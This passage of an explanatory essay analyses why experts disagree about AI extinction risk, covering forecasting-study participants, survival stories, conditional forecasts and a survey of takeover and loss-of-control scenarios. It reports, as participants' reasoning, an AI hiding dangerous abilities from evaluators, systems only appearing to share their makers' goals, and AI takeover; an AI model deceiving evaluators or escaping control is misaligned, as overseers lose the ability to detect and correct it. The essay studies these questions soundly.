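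That sounds like a disagreement about timing, so the moderator asked whether Blake expected dangerous AI to arrive late, or to arrive this century and then take a long time to kill everyone. Blake didn't rule out either. Wesley later asked whether AI far more capable than humans would be harmless or wouldn't come this century, and Blake again said that both were possible. After both questions, it was still unclear whether Blake disagreed about how events would unfold or about when.

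Some people on the concerned side didn't rely on a particular scenario either. Teshi put the chance of extinction at around 60%, but did not mean this as "a strong claim about a specific causal pathway". Teshi expected people to lose control to an AI much more capable than they are, whose aims would then shape the planet.

Still, it is hard to defend a very low forecast without some beliefs about scenarios. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, builds the case for extinction on two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper classifies the ways this could happen as survival stories. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% must give these stories a combined probability of 99.9%. The skeptics mentioned several. AI might remain a tool, for instance, or people might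 keep AI agents under control, gradually merge with AI, or recover from a collapse and be more careful the second time.

Blake could reasonably spread that 99.9% over dozens of scenarios without having a favorite. But AI's goals and people's ability to control it are features of those scenarios, so new information about either would make many of them more or less likely at once, even for someone who distrusts any single scenario.

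The two readings are therefore compatible. The sides disagreed mostly about features of scenarios, such as an AI's goals, the speed of its progress and the human response. They couldn't settle those disagreements because they had different standards of evidence. More detailed scenarios would help show where they disagree, but a skeptic like Gus would probably also need to see a real system behave as the scenario predicts.

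### Questions with a hidden scenario

People often answer a forecasting question with a scenario in mind that the question doesn't mention. The clearest case in the 2023 study is explosive economic growth, which ten participants thought would mean a higher risk and eight a lower one. Both groups were divided. Among the concerned participants, five expected to become more worried and six less worried, while among the skeptics, five expected to become more worried and two less.

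Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, explain how this can happen. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI that could end the world would have a lot in common, so a boom would be a warning. Stella had noticed that the question's fine print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. A boom that met this condition would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems, and a catastrophe would then require those control methods to fail on later systems.

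| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Overall risk | 30% | 10% |

Vincent's overall forecast is 20 percentage points higher than Stella's. If growth explodes, the gap will widen to 59 points. If it doesn't, Stella will be more worried than Vincent. Someone who knew only their overall forecasts would wrongly conclude that Vincent was more pessimistic about the same future.

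The answers were even stranger on whether evaluators will find the three dangerous abilities. Ume, who was concerned, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% but would lower it to 3% if evaluators found them. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them, so an AI that revealed them would probably be friendly. Gus, the skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5% after the same finding, because it would suggest that people were building systems they would find difficult to control. A yes would therefore leave Gus slightly more worried than Ume.

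Participants could also change scenarios between forecasts. This may be why the concerned group answered the question about two growing AI disasters so differently in its ten-minute and hour-long versions. In the short version, six of the eight concerned participants who answered would have become more worried after the disasters, and two less worried. In the long version, three would have become more worried and four less worried, which moved the median response from more worried to less worried.

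The group was so small that one or two people could have changed the median, and at least one of the original eight didn't answer the longer version. But both answers make sense. If the AI that caused the disasters is an early version of one that could kill everyone, the disasters are a bad sign. Someone who had expected the first serious failure to be fatal to humanity, though, might be relieved by two disasters that humanity survived and could learn from.

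Question writers could reduce this problem by specifying what kind of AI caused an event and whether people managed to stop it. But each extra condition makes the event less likely, and a very unlikely event makes a poor crux. As the fine print about human control shows, a condition also helps only if everyone takes it into account.

### What AI researchers think would go wrong

Most surveys of AI experts have asked how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014, in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at around 20% and technical researchers put it at around 7%. These figures don't show what the respondents thought would happen.

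For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and "other". This separates which scenarios researchers find likely from how worried they are, since someone who thinks the risk is 1% can give the same answers as someone who thinks it is 60%.

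One scenario was the kind of takeover most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, in which people lose control to AI systems less suddenly. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

No scenario stood out. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%. But most respondents didn't consider them equally likely. About 77% gave at least one option 5% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the figure would have been about 28, so they were perhaps halfway to complete disagreement.

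Respondents also weren't very confident, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had become less convinced of the *Superintelligence* scenario since they started in the field, though Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may just now expect something else to happen first.

The survey has some serious weaknesses. The scenarios overlapped, and the definition of a catastrophe included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently short of its potential. One reader asked whether this covered a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. It did, but Clarke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the respondents had understood it that way. The responses are also more than six years old and predate ChatGPT's release.

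Even so, the result matters for the 2023 study, because nearly everyone who responded might have belonged to its concerned group. If worried researchers disagree this much about what would go wrong, the group's 20% median combines forecasts of different events. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed such differences within both groups, but left it to future work to establish which scenarios the members believed and how much those scenarios affected their forecasts.

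### From scenarios to policy

Few of these efforts tried to trace a disagreement about policy back to a disagreement about scenarios. Cottier and Shah's diagram of hypotheses comes closest, with arrows that run from beliefs about AI agents to research strategies. But they drew those arrows themselves, rather than starting with two people who disagreed about what to do and working backward.

Clarke and colleagues deliberately left out policy. One reader objected that nobody could use their results to decide whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. Clarke and colleagues agreed, and said they had only wanted to know what researchers thought would go wrong.

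The 2023 study also covered risk but not strategy. Participants forecast whether governments would adopt certain policies and how that would change their estimates of the danger, but they didn't say which policies they wanted. Some of their answers still suggested what they would favor. Wesley, for example, would probably want to fund work on two unsolved problems: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and dealing with systems that only appear to share their makers' goals. Wesley attributed 95% of the danger to these problems and thought people would probably be fine if researchers solved both. Otherwise, Wesley thought the odds were about even.

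Blake thought that elaborate stories about AI were a poor basis for forecasts, but wanted governments and universities to come up with worst-case scenarios and take precautions against them. Blake was also the skeptic who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% risk. Blake and Wesley might therefore have agreed on much policy while disagreeing about almost everything the study measured.

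The survey of long-term outcomes suggests where the two groups might have disagreed about policy. The median skeptic thought the most likely bad outcome by 2100 was people using AI to make others' lives miserable, which is a reason to restrict surveillance. The median concerned participant thought it was an AI that intentionally kills everyone, which is a reason to check models for dangerous goals before deployment. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, but FRI's question treated AI as a single risk, and nobody asked them how to divide the money between those two dangers.
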